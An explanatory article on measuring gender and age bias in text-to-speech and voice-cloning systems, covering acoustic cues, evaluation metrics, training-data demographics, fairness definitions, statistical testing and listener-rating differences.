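# Bias in Speech Synthesis Across Gender and Age: Evidence and Measurement

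## How a synthetic voice is made and scored

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. It is used in screen readers, navigation apps, audiobooks and phone agents, and by people who speak through a communication device. Current systems can imitate a particular person from a few seconds of recording. The results are not equally good for all groups of speakers. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3-TTS, an open system from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a female voice and for a male one. On a measure that roughly counts the distinct voices in a set, the female requests scored 16.6 and the male requests 28.1. Requests for girls' voices scored 6.5 and those for boys' voices 25.2. A disparity is a difference like this between groups in any measured property of the output.

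### Where the voice comes from

The oldest arrangement is a fixed voice, where a developer records one or more speakers, trains the system on the recordings and offers the resulting voices as presets. A system with many presets can store each voice's speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. *LibriTTS* (Zen, Dang and colleagues, 2019) used a table of such embeddings for the readers in its training data. Users can only choose from the presets, so a child who wants a child's voice needs the developer to have included one.

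Instead of offering a menu of voices, voice cloning, or zero-shot TTS, imitates a real speaker from a short reference recording, without further training. Qwen3-TTS can do this with three seconds of audio, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). A disparity in voice cloning usually means that the copy sounds less like the original for some speakers than for others.

In instruction-guided TTS, users describe the voice they want in words, such as "an elderly woman". The description leaves most of the voice unspecified, so the system has to choose the rest. It may produce a voice of the wrong gender or age, which is a failure of controllability. It may also match the description but produce nearly the same voice every time, which is a failure of speaker diversity and the problem Lin and colleagues found. If the user does not mention gender, the output usually still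 sounds male or female, and researchers call the system's choice "voice assignment".

Qwen3-TTS has separate variants for using preset voices, cloning voices and creating voices from text descriptions. Lin and colleagues tested only the description variant, so their result does not apply to the quality of the model's cloned voices.

### From text to audio

TTSonic, a system from ByteDance, illustrates the usual sequence of steps. In *TTSonic*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model first predicts a series of speech tokens from the text. Each token is one of 16,384 sound units and covers 40 milliseconds, so a second of speech takes 25 tokens. The developers shaped the tokens through training on speech recognition, so that they hold the words, rhythm and intonation but as little as possible of the speaker's own sound.

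An acoustic model then turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands at 50 points per second. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a plausible spectrogram. Speaker information enters at this stage. A separate model, the speaker encoder, computes an embedding of 192 numbers from the reference recording, and the acoustic model conditions its output on that embedding. For a closer copy, the acoustic model can also start the sequence with the reference recording's spectrogram and continue from there. Finally, a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform of 24,000 samples per second.

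When the user supplies only a description, another module generates the 192 numbers from it. This module also starts from random noise, so one description can yield many voices. It was trained on embeddings of real speech paired with descriptions. If the training speech includes few old women, the module has few examples of what "an elderly woman" can sound like.

Qwen3-TTS uses speaker information earlier. Its 12.5 Hz version represents speech as sixteen parallel layers of tokens, one mainly for content and fifteen for acoustic detail, including much of what makes a voice recognisable. The developers trained the speaker encoder together with the language model, and a written description of the voice precedes the text in the model's input. A narrow range of female voices could therefore arise in the language model of Qwen3-TTS, whereas in TTSonic the first place to look would be the module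 that generates embeddings. Nearly all bias studies have only measurements of the finished audio, which cannot distinguish between these causes.

### What makes a voice sound male, female, young or old

The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate and produce a buzz, which is then filtered by the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The vocal tract strengthens certain frequencies, known as formants. Pitch and formants together account for 98.8 percent of the perceived difference between men's and women's voices, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*. The same paper gives typical values of about 120 Hz and an 18 cm vocal tract for men, and about 200 Hz and 15 cm for women. Testosterone causes most of the difference at puberty, when it enlarges the larynx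 and lengthens the vocal folds.

A tube closed at one end is a simple model of how vocal tract length affects formants. Its neighbouring resonances are c / 2L apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. With c at 350 metres per second, the spacing is about 970 Hz for an 18 cm tract and about 1,170 Hz for a 15 cm tract. Software that raised a man's pitch to 200 Hz without changing his formants would not produce a typical woman's voice.

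Children's short vocal folds give them high pitch, and their short vocal tracts give them high formants. Citing earlier studies, *Adults' Perception of Children's Vowel Production* reports that the tract measures only 6 to 8 cm at birth and that boys and girls under 12 do not differ in pitch. Adults can still usually tell them apart. In *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, Cartei and Reby (2013) altered the formant spacing in recordings of four eight-year-olds, and listeners' judgements shifted gradually between boy and girl. A system that had learned to mark gender mainly by pitch would therefore do little to distinguish boys' voices from girls'.

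Ageing affects men's and women's voices differently. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023) measured the pitch of 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93. Women's pitch fell from 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60 and then held steady. Men's stayed at 124 Hz until about 60 and rose to 136.5 Hz by 90. The gap between the sexes shrinks from about 99 Hz to about 61 Hz over adult life. Aspects of voice quality such as roughness and breath noise also change, but *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review of the ageing larynx, finds that their measurements vary with sex, task, recording conditions and software.

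Older people also tend to speak more slowly. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, women aged 20 to 25 spoke 4.21 syllables per second and women aged 60 to 65 spoke 3.54, though the study had only 18 women in all. When asked to sound older, men in their early forties lowered their pitch from 122 to 109 Hz, the reverse of what Gisladottir and colleagues measured in men past 60. The stereotype of an old man's voice therefore differs from how old men actually sound, and a system trained on acted speech could learn that stereotype. TTSonic encodes speaking rate in the tokens rather than the speaker embedding, so a cloned voice could have an older person's timbre and a younger person's tempo.

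None of these cues reveals how a speaker identifies. Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, reviewed 45 studies of gender-diverse voices. Pitch was the strongest predictor of the gender that listeners perceived, yet several studies found that listeners heard transgender women as more masculine than cisgender women, and one found that they placed non-binary speakers in between. In some of the studies, but not in others, transgender and non-binary listeners rated voices differently from cisgender listeners. The software that sorts synthetic voices into male and female has the same limit. Lin and colleagues state that their classifier captures perceived vocal characteristics, not gender identity. A synthetic voice has no gender identity, but a person whose voice is cloned does, so the distinction matters in practice for them. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot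 Text-to-Speech*, call speakers who identify as not cisgender "gender-expansive" and rely on these speakers' own accounts of their gender. Their comparison speakers came from a general corpus, and Francis and colleagues only assumed that most of them were cisgender.

### The standard scores

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings of speech quality, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Zen and colleagues collected these ratings for synthetic versions of six audiobook readers. Speech from their best model averaged about 4.43 for the three women and 3.96 for the three men. The readers' real recordings scored almost the same, at 4.60 for the women and 4.56 for the men, which suggests that the gap came from the synthesis rather than a general preference for women's voices. Zen and colleagues suspected that their model's settings were poorly suited to male voices. Six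 readers are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general.

A MOS for naturalness does not measure whether a voice resembles the right person or has the requested age. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Position*, a critique of TTS evaluation, that ratings of good systems now cluster near the top of the scale and can shift with playback conditions and even a listener's mood. Because listening tests are expensive, many developers use an automatic MOS predictor, a model trained on past ratings. Its accuracy drops on speech unlike its training data, which is a reason to check it separately for each group of speakers.

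Word error rate (WER) measures whether the words came out right. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and software compares the transcript with the intended text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the text. One dropped word and one misheard word in a ten-word sentence give a WER of 20 percent. The recogniser's own mistakes also raise the WER, so a recogniser that handles children's speech badly will make a good synthetic child's voice look unintelligible. On the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval, a common test of voice cloning, Zhang and colleagues list a WER of 2.14 percent for human recordings and 1.02 percent for the best synthetic system. A low WER therefore partly reflects how well the speech suits the recogniser. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that systems optimised for low WER tend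 towards monotone speech.

Speaker similarity is how close a cloned voice is to the original. Listeners can rate it, but most papers compute it from the embeddings of the reference recording (a) and of the clone (b), as the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. On the same English test, the real recordings score 0.734 and the best system scores 0.788. A clone can't sound more like a speaker than the speaker does, so scores at this level must reflect something besides the voice. Yang and colleagues note that embeddings shift with the microphone, the background noise and the words spoken. A clone that reproduces the acoustics of its reference recording may therefore score higher. They also point out that developers train speaker encoders to tell people apart, which is a different task from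 rating how similar two voices sound.

Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) came into wide use with the systems of the 2000s. It needs a real recording of the same speaker saying the same sentence. Software aligns the two versions in time, cuts them into short slices, and summarises the broad shape of each slice's spectrum in a set of coefficients. For one pair of slices, with coefficients c₁, c₂, … and c′₁, c′₂, …, the distortion in decibels is

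MCD = (10 / ln 10) × √( 2 Σ (c_d − c′_d)² )

The final MCD score is the average over all slices, and a lower score means the synthetic speech is closer to the recording. MCD largely leaves out pitch, and a good reading scores worse if it differs from the recorded one. MCD also can't be used for a voice made from a description, because there is no original recording to compare it with.

The length of the reference recording affects some of these numbers. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 cloning systems in *RVCBench* and found that speaker similarity rose and MCD fell as the recording grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, with little gain after that. Comparisons between men and women, or between old and young speakers, can therefore mislead if one group's reference recordings are shorter. Most papers also publish only an average over the whole test set, which Yang and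 colleagues warn can hide poor quality for small groups. Breaking the averages down by group requires deciding what counts as equal treatment, and Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) set out seven definitions in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*.

### Who is in the training data

LibriTTS, a corpus of volunteers reading audiobooks, has one of the clearest records of speaker gender. Zen and colleagues report 1,185 female and 1,271 male speakers (48 percent women) in 586 hours of English, but no ages. The hours may be split less evenly between women and men, because their filtering left some readers with far more audio than others.

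VCTK, a studio corpus popular for multi-speaker work, is much smaller, with 109 speakers and 44 hours of speech. Jin and colleagues used it to compare age groups ranging from under 20 to over 30, so speakers aged 35 and 75 would fall into the same group.

Common Voice, a public collection of sentences recorded by volunteers, reports almost no transgender participants, according to Francis and colleagues. In GLOBE, a corpus of accented English, a classifier guessed the gender of speakers who had not given one. Francis and colleagues warn that such classifiers often fail on voices in the ambiguous range. They found only two speech datasets that explicitly include queer speakers.

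The largest corpora come from the internet, where nobody asks speakers their age or gender. *Emilia* (2025) describes 101,654 hours of online video and podcast speech in six languages, which its creators sorted by language and speaking style. Its successor, *Emilia2* (2026), has 229,000 hours in 41 languages. Models estimated each speaker's perceived age and gender in *Emilia2*, but only for the examples that its creators paired with written voice descriptions, about 4.5 percent of the total. A system trained on those pairs therefore learns what "elderly" sounds like from another model's estimates.

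The Qwen Team reports training Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages but gives no breakdown by gender or age. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its female voices are so alike because the training data included fewer women or because of how the model learned from their speech.

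## How a difference between groups is defined and calculated

Most formal definitions of fairness come from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject". An auditor can compare the rates at which a classifier accepts women and men. Audio is harder to compare because two synthetic versions of the same sentence differ as waveforms even when the voice is the same, so a direct comparison would show differences everywhere.

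Lin, Tsai and colleagues use a function they call the read-out, written s, to turn each piece of audio into a number, and the auditor compares these numbers between groups. The read-out can be a mean opinion score (MOS), a word error rate (WER), a speaker similarity score or a classifier's estimate of how female a voice sounds. Many systems produce different audio each time they receive the same input, so the comparison has to cover many outputs per group.

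Some of the survey's seven definitions suit TTS better than others. Fairness through unawareness only forbids giving the system an explicit gender or age label, which achieves little in speech because the voice reveals both. Equalised odds compares groups among cases with the same correct answer, and robustness compares how much noise or poor equipment worsens each group's results. Lin, Tsai and colleagues point out that both need a correct answer, which freely generated speech lacks. Voice cloning is a partial exception, since the auditor can check the output against the intended text and the original speaker. Demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and output association equality need only a read-out. The last definition, validity, concerns whether the read-out measures the right thing.

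### Three definitions in symbols

Let Y be the system's output, G the group, and g and g′ any two groups. Demographic parity holds when the read-out has the same distribution, L, in every group:

L( s(Y) | G = g ) = L( s(Y) | G = g′ )

For cloned voices scored on speaker similarity, this rule means that women and men get the same mix of close and poor copies. It only makes sense for properties that should not depend on the group. If the measured property were pitch, even accurate clones would break the rule, because women's voices are usually higher than men's.

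Output association equality comes from research on text generators, where auditors compare properties such as the toxicity of the text. In its simpler form, only the averages, E, have to match, within a tolerance ε:

| E[ s(Y) | G = g ] − E[ s(Y) | G = g′ ] | ≤ ε

A system can pass this test but fail demographic parity. Suppose every woman's clone scores 0.7 for similarity, while half of the men's clones score 0.5 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.7, but only men risk a poor copy. The survey also defines a stricter form of output association equality that compares whole distributions. For speech synthesis, that form and demographic parity are nearly the same test.

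Counterfactual fairness is about individuals. A system satisfies it if the result for a given speaker would have been the same had that speaker's gender or age been different and nothing else had changed. Nobody can observe this directly, so the practical test alters the input:

ψ( M(X), M(T(X)) ) ≤ ε

Here M is the system and X is the input. T is a transformation that replaces the features linked to one group with those of another, and ψ measures how far apart the two outputs are. An auditor could convert a woman's recording to sound like a man, clone both versions and compare the quality of the clones.

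T is the weak point because gender and age affect the whole voice, and no current method can change one of them alone. Conversion software also leaves artifacts in the audio, so Lin, Tsai and colleagues warn that a failed test may reflect those artifacts rather than the speaker's group. Written descriptions are easier to edit, since an auditor can replace "woman" with "man" and keep every other word. But two runs of the same prompt can produce different voices, so the auditor has to measure that variation before choosing ε.

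### Whose gender or age counts

In voice cloning, G is the group of the person in the reference recording. Instruction-guided TTS uses no reference recording, so G is defined by the wording of the prompt. In tests of controllability and speaker diversity, the prompt names the group, as in "a female voice". In tests of voice assignment, the prompt contains only a cue that people associate with a group, such as a job title.

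Results from voice cloning and from text prompts support different conclusions. If clones of older women score badly, older women who clone their voices get a worse product. A narrow range of voices for the prompt "an elderly woman" may instead affect other users, such as a young man casting an audio drama. A test of prompts also doesn't measure how faithfully the same system would clone a real older woman's voice.

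### Four questions and two kinds of harm

Lin, Dong and colleagues sort earlier research on TTS bias into work on stereotypes, output quality and controllability, and add speaker diversity as a fourth concern. Each of these four concerns involves a different comparison.

| Question | Groups compared | Typical read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Is quality equal? | Copied speakers, or prompts | MOS, WER or speaker similarity |
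| Is controllability equal? | Requested genders or ages | Share of outputs that match the request |
| Is speaker diversity equal? | Requested genders or ages | Number of distinct voices in a set |
| Is voice assignment free of stereotype? | Prompts with different jobs or other cues | Share of outputs that sound female |

Controllability is the most like a classifier problem, because the request specifies the correct answer. Speaker diversity is the least like one, because the auditor has to score a set of outputs rather than a single clip. The sets must be the same size, since larger sets tend to score higher. Lin, Dong and colleagues apply demographic parity to diversity by requiring that repeated requests for a female voice produce as varied a set as repeated requests for a male one. Qwen3-TTS fails this test badly because its range of female voices is much narrower, although more than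 88 percent of its outputs match the requested gender for both women and men.

Fairness in voice assignment can be defined in more than one way. Output association equality requires the share of female voices to be the same for "nurse" and "engineer". A system that used a female voice for every prompt would meet this standard, but it would get the worst possible result, 100 percent, on the Stereotype Audio Score, a measure in the survey that takes the larger of the male and female shares. Researchers could instead compare the output with the actual workforce and accept mostly female nurses as accurate. Calculation can't settle which standard is right, so researchers have to state which one they use.

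The four questions also involve different harms. Lin, Tsai and colleagues distinguish allocative harm, where a system unfairly distributes resources, opportunities or information, from representational harm, where it lowers a group's social standing. A service causes allocative harm if it works less well for some people, such as a voice bank whose clones of women sound less like the originals. Representational harm, which can affect people who never use the product, includes stereotyping, erasure and homogenisation, where a system reduces a varied group to one uniform version.

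The measure an audit uses determines which harm it can detect. An audit that used only MOS would not detect a problem with a system that gave every nurse a high-quality female voice. Low speaker diversity can cause both harms. If all of a system's synthetic girls sound alike, it homogenises girls. Developers also train other speech software on synthetic voices, and Lin, Dong and colleagues warn that a narrow range of children's voices could make that software work worse. Real children would then receive poorer service.

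### Measuring the gap

Let m(g) be the score of group g, μ the average of the scores and k the number of groups. Two common summaries are:

largest gap = max | m(g) − m(g′) |

variance-based spread = √( (1/k) Σ ( m(g) − μ )² )

The largest gap depends only on the best and worst groups. If four age groups have word error rates (WERs) of 12, 4, 4 and 4 percent, the largest gap is 8 points and the spread, measured as the population standard deviation, is about 3.5. With WERs of 12, 12, 4 and 4 percent, the largest gap is still 8 points, although twice as many groups get poor results, and the spread rises to 4. With two groups, the spread is always half the gap, so it adds no information.

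Other measures compare each group with a reference group, r:

parity difference = | m(g) − m(r) |

disparate impact ratio = m(g) / m(r)

Equal treatment gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. People often judge the ratio by the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent hiring discrimination, which probably include the four-fifths rule.

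The four-fifths rule was written for selection rates, and it gives arbitrary results for error rates. Suppose clones of men have a WER of 4 percent and clones of women 6 percent. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.67, which fails the rule. Expressed as word accuracy, the same results are 96 and 94 percent, and their ratio of 0.98 passes easily. The parity difference is 2 points either way. Accuracy ratios can pass even when error rates differ greatly: WERs of 1 and 20 percent give 80/99, or 0.81, although one group has twenty times as many errors.

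Ratios of MOS are no better, because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0. Average ratings of 4.5 and 3.7 give a ratio of 0.82, which passes. If the same listeners had used a scale from 0 to 4, the averages would be 3.5 and 2.7, and the ratio of 0.77 would fail. If a study publishes each group's score, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Anuprabha M, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, used both reference-group measures on F5-TTS, an open cloning system. They compared healthy speakers with speakers who have dysarthria, a motor disorder that can make speech slurred and slow. One of their scores was the drop in WER from a speaker's own recording to the clone. Before taking the ratio they applied a softmax, which replaces each group's score m with e^m divided by the sum of those terms over all groups. They also inverted the result, so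 that the reference group ends up on top. The sum cancels, which leaves:

ratio = e^m(r) / e^m(g) = e^−( m(g) − m(r) )

The ratio is therefore just the parity difference in another form. For severe dysarthria the difference was 0.52, and e^−0.52 is 0.59, the ratio they published. If they had entered the error rates as percentages, the difference would have been 52 and the ratio almost zero. An ordinary ratio would be the same in either unit. They rated ratios of 0.59 and 0.75 as poor and 0.81 and 0.87 as good, which fits a cut-off at four-fifths, but for the WER scores that cut-off has no connection with the legal four-fifths rule.

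### Why the number of speakers matters most

A test with 500 clips sounds large. If ten people recorded 50 clips each, however, it contains only ten voices, and a speaker who is hard to clone will score badly on most of their clips. The effective number of independent clips is:

N / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

A set of N clips, with n from each speaker, carries as much information as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent clips. The within-speaker correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike the scores are for clips from the same speaker than for clips from different speakers. If 10 speakers each contribute 50 clips and ρ is 0.3, the 500 clips are equivalent to 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 32, independent clips. The margin of error is therefore about four times as wide as it would be if all 500 were independent.

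Recording more clips of the same people barely helps, because ten speakers with this correlation can never provide more information than about 33 independent clips. Twenty speakers with 25 clips each also make 500 clips, but these provide as much information as about 61 independent clips.

One person's voice usually distorts a comparison between groups more than a comparison between systems. When two systems clone the same people, a voice that is difficult to clone lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Men and women in a test are different people, so this effect doesn't cancel when their scores are compared. If a test includes only five women, one unusual voice among them can be enough to produce a gender gap.

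Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, describe a way to calculate an honest margin of error. They developed it for comparing two speech recognisers. For a gap between women and men, it works as follows:

1. Draw women at random from the test set until the sample has as many as the original, returning each one after the draw. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
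2. Keep all the clips of every woman drawn, and count them again each time she appears.
3. Do the same for the men, and calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the gaps is the confidence interval.

The ordinary bootstrap draws individual clips, treating those from the same speaker as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Liu and Peng simulated 3,000 utterances with a known difference between two recognisers. When the utterances came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary method's 95 percent intervals contained the true difference only 41 percent of the time. Drawing whole blocks raised this to 96 percent. On 25,741 utterances from real meetings, drawing whole blocks roughly doubled the width of the interval.

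This method cannot make up for a small test. Liu and Peng's proof that it works assumes that the number of blocks grows without limit, and a group of five speakers allows only 126 different samples. The method also requires the auditor to know who is speaking in each clip. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) avoids this requirement by estimating the blocks before resampling them.

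Tests of instruction-guided TTS have no recorded speakers, but their clips cluster by prompt wording. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show with a text model how much wording can matter. They wrote prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women and counted outputs with stereotyped words. The rate for the worst-affected group was 23 percent when the model continued a story and 4 percent when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor with a 5 percent limit would have flagged all four groups in the stories and none in the memos.

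Lin, Dong and colleagues used five wordings for each requested gender or age and 3,000 clips per request. They calculated confidence intervals from random halves of those clips. The intervals show how much the scores would change if the system generated the clips again, but not how much they would change with other wordings.

### Combining gender and age

A gap between men and women can come from another difference between the two groups. In the study by Anuprabha M and colleagues, the parity difference for the WER score was 0.37 for men and 0.21 for women. But all three speakers with severe dysarthria were men, so the study cannot separate the effect of gender from that of severity. Age can distort a gender comparison in the same way if the women in a test are older than the men.

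Intersectional reporting gives a separate score for each combination of gender and age, such as girls, boys, older women and older men. It can reveal groups that do worse than the average for their gender or their age group suggests. If girls score lowest, separate penalties for being female and for being young may have added up, so the score does not prove that the two disadvantages reinforce each other. Lin, Dong and colleagues therefore speak of compounding only if the gender gap is wider in the worst-scoring age group than in any other.

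In the CapSpeech-NAR system, young women's voices were the least diverse, scoring 12.4 against 13.3 for young men. That gap of 0.9 was smaller than the 2.9 gap between girls and boys, so there was no compounding. Qwen3-TTS did show compounding, because girls' voices were the least diverse and the gap between girls and boys was also the widest, at 18.7 points, against 10.4 for young adults.

Each combination contains few people, however. Forty speakers divided evenly by gender and four age ranges leave five per combination. Eight combinations also make 28 pairs to compare, so at the usual 5 percent significance level, an auditor would expect one or two false alarms even if the system treated everyone identically. The largest gap produced by chance also grows with the number of groups, from an average of about 1.1 standard errors between two groups to about 2.8 between the best and worst of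 eight. Lin, Tsai and colleagues mention the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study reports. The correction makes small gaps harder to confirm, so a small study that finds no significant difference has not shown that the groups are equal.

### When equal scores mislead

A system with a WER of 40 percent for both women and men has no gap, but its results for women are far worse than those of a system with 4 percent for men and 6 percent for women. A developer could also close a gap by making the clones worse for the group that has better ones. Lin, Tsai and colleagues accept that a narrow gap, as a measure of disparity, is no evidence of fairness if everyone gets poor results. An evaluation therefore has to report the worst-served group's score alongside the gap.

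Equal scores can also come from a faulty measure. The survey's validity definition covers this case:

P( L | C, G = g ) = P( L | C, G = g′ )

C is the property that matters, such as how well people understand the speech, and L is the measured value. Two voices that people understand equally well should have the same chance of any given WER, whichever group they belong to. A recogniser that handles children's speech badly breaks this rule and can hide a real gap or create a false one. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points of error to every child's voice. If people misunderstand 6 percent of the words in adults' clones and 4 percent in children's, the measured WER will be 6 percent for both. Yang and colleagues warn that WER and speaker similarity inherit the biases of the models that compute them, and that raters' backgrounds can shape their judgements. They call for audits of both.

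A voice clone can get a better score than the original speaker because it has lost features it was meant to reproduce. Anuprabha M and colleagues found that clones of people with severe dysarthria had far lower WERs than the speakers' own recordings. That extra clarity might be welcome in a communication aid, but the team wanted realistic dysarthric speech for training recognisers, and the clones had lost part of the impairment. When they added the clones to a recogniser's training data, its WER fell from 53 to 37 percent for one mildly affected test speaker and rose from 88 to 94 percent for one severely affected test speaker.

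## Whether listeners and automatic scores judge all voices alike

A mean opinion score (MOS) can depend on who took part in the listening test. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether men and women rate speech alike. They used BVCC, the only dataset their software supports that records the gender of both listeners and speakers. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), who describe the dataset in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, built it from 38 clips from each of 187 sources, which included human recordings, TTS systems and voice conversion systems (software that makes one person's recording sound like someone else). Most of the clips came from two long-running competitions, the Blizzard Challenge and the Voice Conversion Challenge. Each clip was rated for naturalness, from 1 to 5, by eight of the 304 Japanese listeners.

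Ren and colleagues analysed the training portion of 4,974 clips and found these averages:

| Listeners | Male speakers | Female speakers | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.925 | 3.065 | 2.988 |
| Women | 2.822 | 2.964 | 2.886 |

Male listeners gave ratings about 0.10 higher than female listeners did, whatever the speaker's gender. Both groups rated female speakers higher than male speakers, men by 0.140 and women by 0.142. Because these gaps are nearly equal, the share of men on a panel hardly affects a comparison of female and male voices, provided the same panel rates both. The share has more effect on comparisons between studies with different panels.

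Ren and colleagues report a p-value of 4.58 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the gap between men's and women's ratings. Their test treats some 39,000 ratings as independent, but the ratings came from only about 300 people, and some of them rated more generously than others. With 141 men and 159 women, a gap of 0.10 points is significant at the 5 percent level only if the standard deviation of listeners' average ratings is below about 0.45 points. They don't report that standard deviation.

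Other evidence on listeners' gender is thin. In *ParsVoice* (2025), which presents a Persian speech corpus, 11 men rated the naturalness of cloned speech 3.76 on average, and 11 women rated it 3.46. In *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 107 listeners rate film and television dialogue, most of it cleaned up by software. Their statistical model accounted for repeated ratings by the same person. Men's and women's ratings differed by 2.1 points on a scale of 100, equivalent to about 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, which was far from significant (p = 0.439). A gap as large as the one in BVCC may well exist, but confirming it takes more than a hundred listeners.

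The gap between male and female listeners' ratings in BVCC shrank as quality rose. It was 0.167 for clips with an overall MOS between 1 and 2, 0.124 between 2 and 3, 0.097 between 3 and 4, and 0.030 between 4 and 5. Ren and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since ratings near 5 have little room to differ. The best current systems score near the top of the scale, so their results should depend little on the panel's gender mix, which matters more for speakers whose voices are cloned badly.

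### Why female voices scored higher in BVCC

The preference for female speakers could come from the choice of systems and voices. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that BVCC combines systems trained on different people's recordings, which makes it hard to tell a better system from a better-liked voice. Blizzard teams typically had hours of speech or thousands of sentences to work with, while voice conversion teams often had only about 80 sentences per speaker, from non-professional speakers. All of the worst-rated systems were voice conversion systems. If the Blizzard voices were more often female, women's voices would score higher even if every system treated men and women equally. Ren and colleagues did not adjust their averages for this.

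The human recordings in BVCC give some evidence that listeners do prefer women's voices. Listeners rated women's recordings slightly higher than men's, at the edge of significance (p = 0.05), and clearly preferred professional speakers. But recording quality also affects these ratings. The same speaker provided the voice for the 2008 and 2009 Blizzard Challenges, and listeners rated the 2009 recordings significantly higher, apparently because the audio was cleaner. Comparing female and male voices produced by the same system would be a fairer test, and the voice conversion entries would allow this if their target speakers included both.

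### Whether averaged ratings favour men

Ren and colleagues also trained SSL-MOS, a widely used automatic MOS predictor, on each clip's average rating, with no information about gender. On new clips, its mean squared error was 0.372 against men's ratings and 0.430, or 16 percent larger, against women's. When they averaged the scores for each system, the errors were 0.141 and 0.194, a difference of 38 percent. They concluded that averaged ratings encode male standards.

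The averages don't support that conclusion. Each clip had an average of 3.6 male and 4.25 female raters, so the combined score lies slightly closer to the women's. Even a predictor centred exactly on the men's average would be only 0.10 too high for women, which would add 0.01 (0.10²) to the squared error, less than the 0.058 gap to be explained.

A wider spread in women's ratings explains more of it. Their standard deviations were 1.175 for male speakers and 1.271 for female speakers, compared with 1.137 and 1.205 for men's ratings. The variance of women's ratings was therefore about 9 percent larger. If a predictor's scores are rescaled to fit as well as possible, the remaining error is

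MSE = (1 − r²) σ²

where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings, and σ² is the variance of the ratings. The correlations were nearly equal, at 0.806 for men and 0.802 for women. Together with the wider spread, they imply an error about 11 percent larger for women, which is most of the 16 percent. This is a rough estimate because it uses the variance of individual ratings, while the predictor's target was an average for each clip.

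For whole systems, the same calculation gives about 23 percent, which leaves more of the 38 percent unexplained. The rest could arise if the predictor scores all speech too high. If it overshot men's ratings by 0.2, it would overshoot women's by 0.3, and the squared errors would be 0.04 and 0.09. Researchers could check this by rescaling the predictions separately for each group before comparing the errors. The near-equal correlations already indicate that SSL-MOS matches women's ranking of clips about as well as it matches men's.

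To reduce the errors, Ren and colleagues added a second branch to the predictor. The original branch still predicts the overall average score for a clip, while the new branch predicts the men's or the women's average, depending on whether it receives a 1 or a 0. The error fell from 0.372 to 0.332 for men and from 0.430 to 0.366 for women. After the two branches were trained together, the original branch did almost as well, with errors of 0.335 for men and 0.366 for women. Most of the benefit therefore came from the joint training, and predicting separate scores for men and women added very little.

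Automatic predictors can also fail for reasons unrelated to gender. When Cooper and Yamagishi ran an earlier predictor, MOSNet, on their clips, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with listeners' ratings. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises authors to justify their choice of predictor, check that its training data resembles the speech under test, and label the result "predicted MOS". Bias research also depends on these tools. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of language models that take speech as input, checks its synthetic test voices with a predictor called UTMOS and the speech recogniser Whisper. Neither tool's results differ significantly by gender, but that is reassuring only if both tools treat female and male voices alike.

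### Listeners over 60

Age made a much larger difference than gender in the experiment by Torcoli and colleagues, which compared 40 people aged 20 to 30 with 67 people aged 60 to 95, none of whom used hearing aids. The younger group's average ratings of four versions of the same dialogue differed by 4.4 to 21.9 points out of 100. In every older group, the largest of those differences was 8.4 points or less, and the smallest was not significant. This was true even of older people with normal hearing, who rated clean speech about the same as the younger group did. Hearing loss separately lowered older listeners' ratings by an average of 10 to 18 points.

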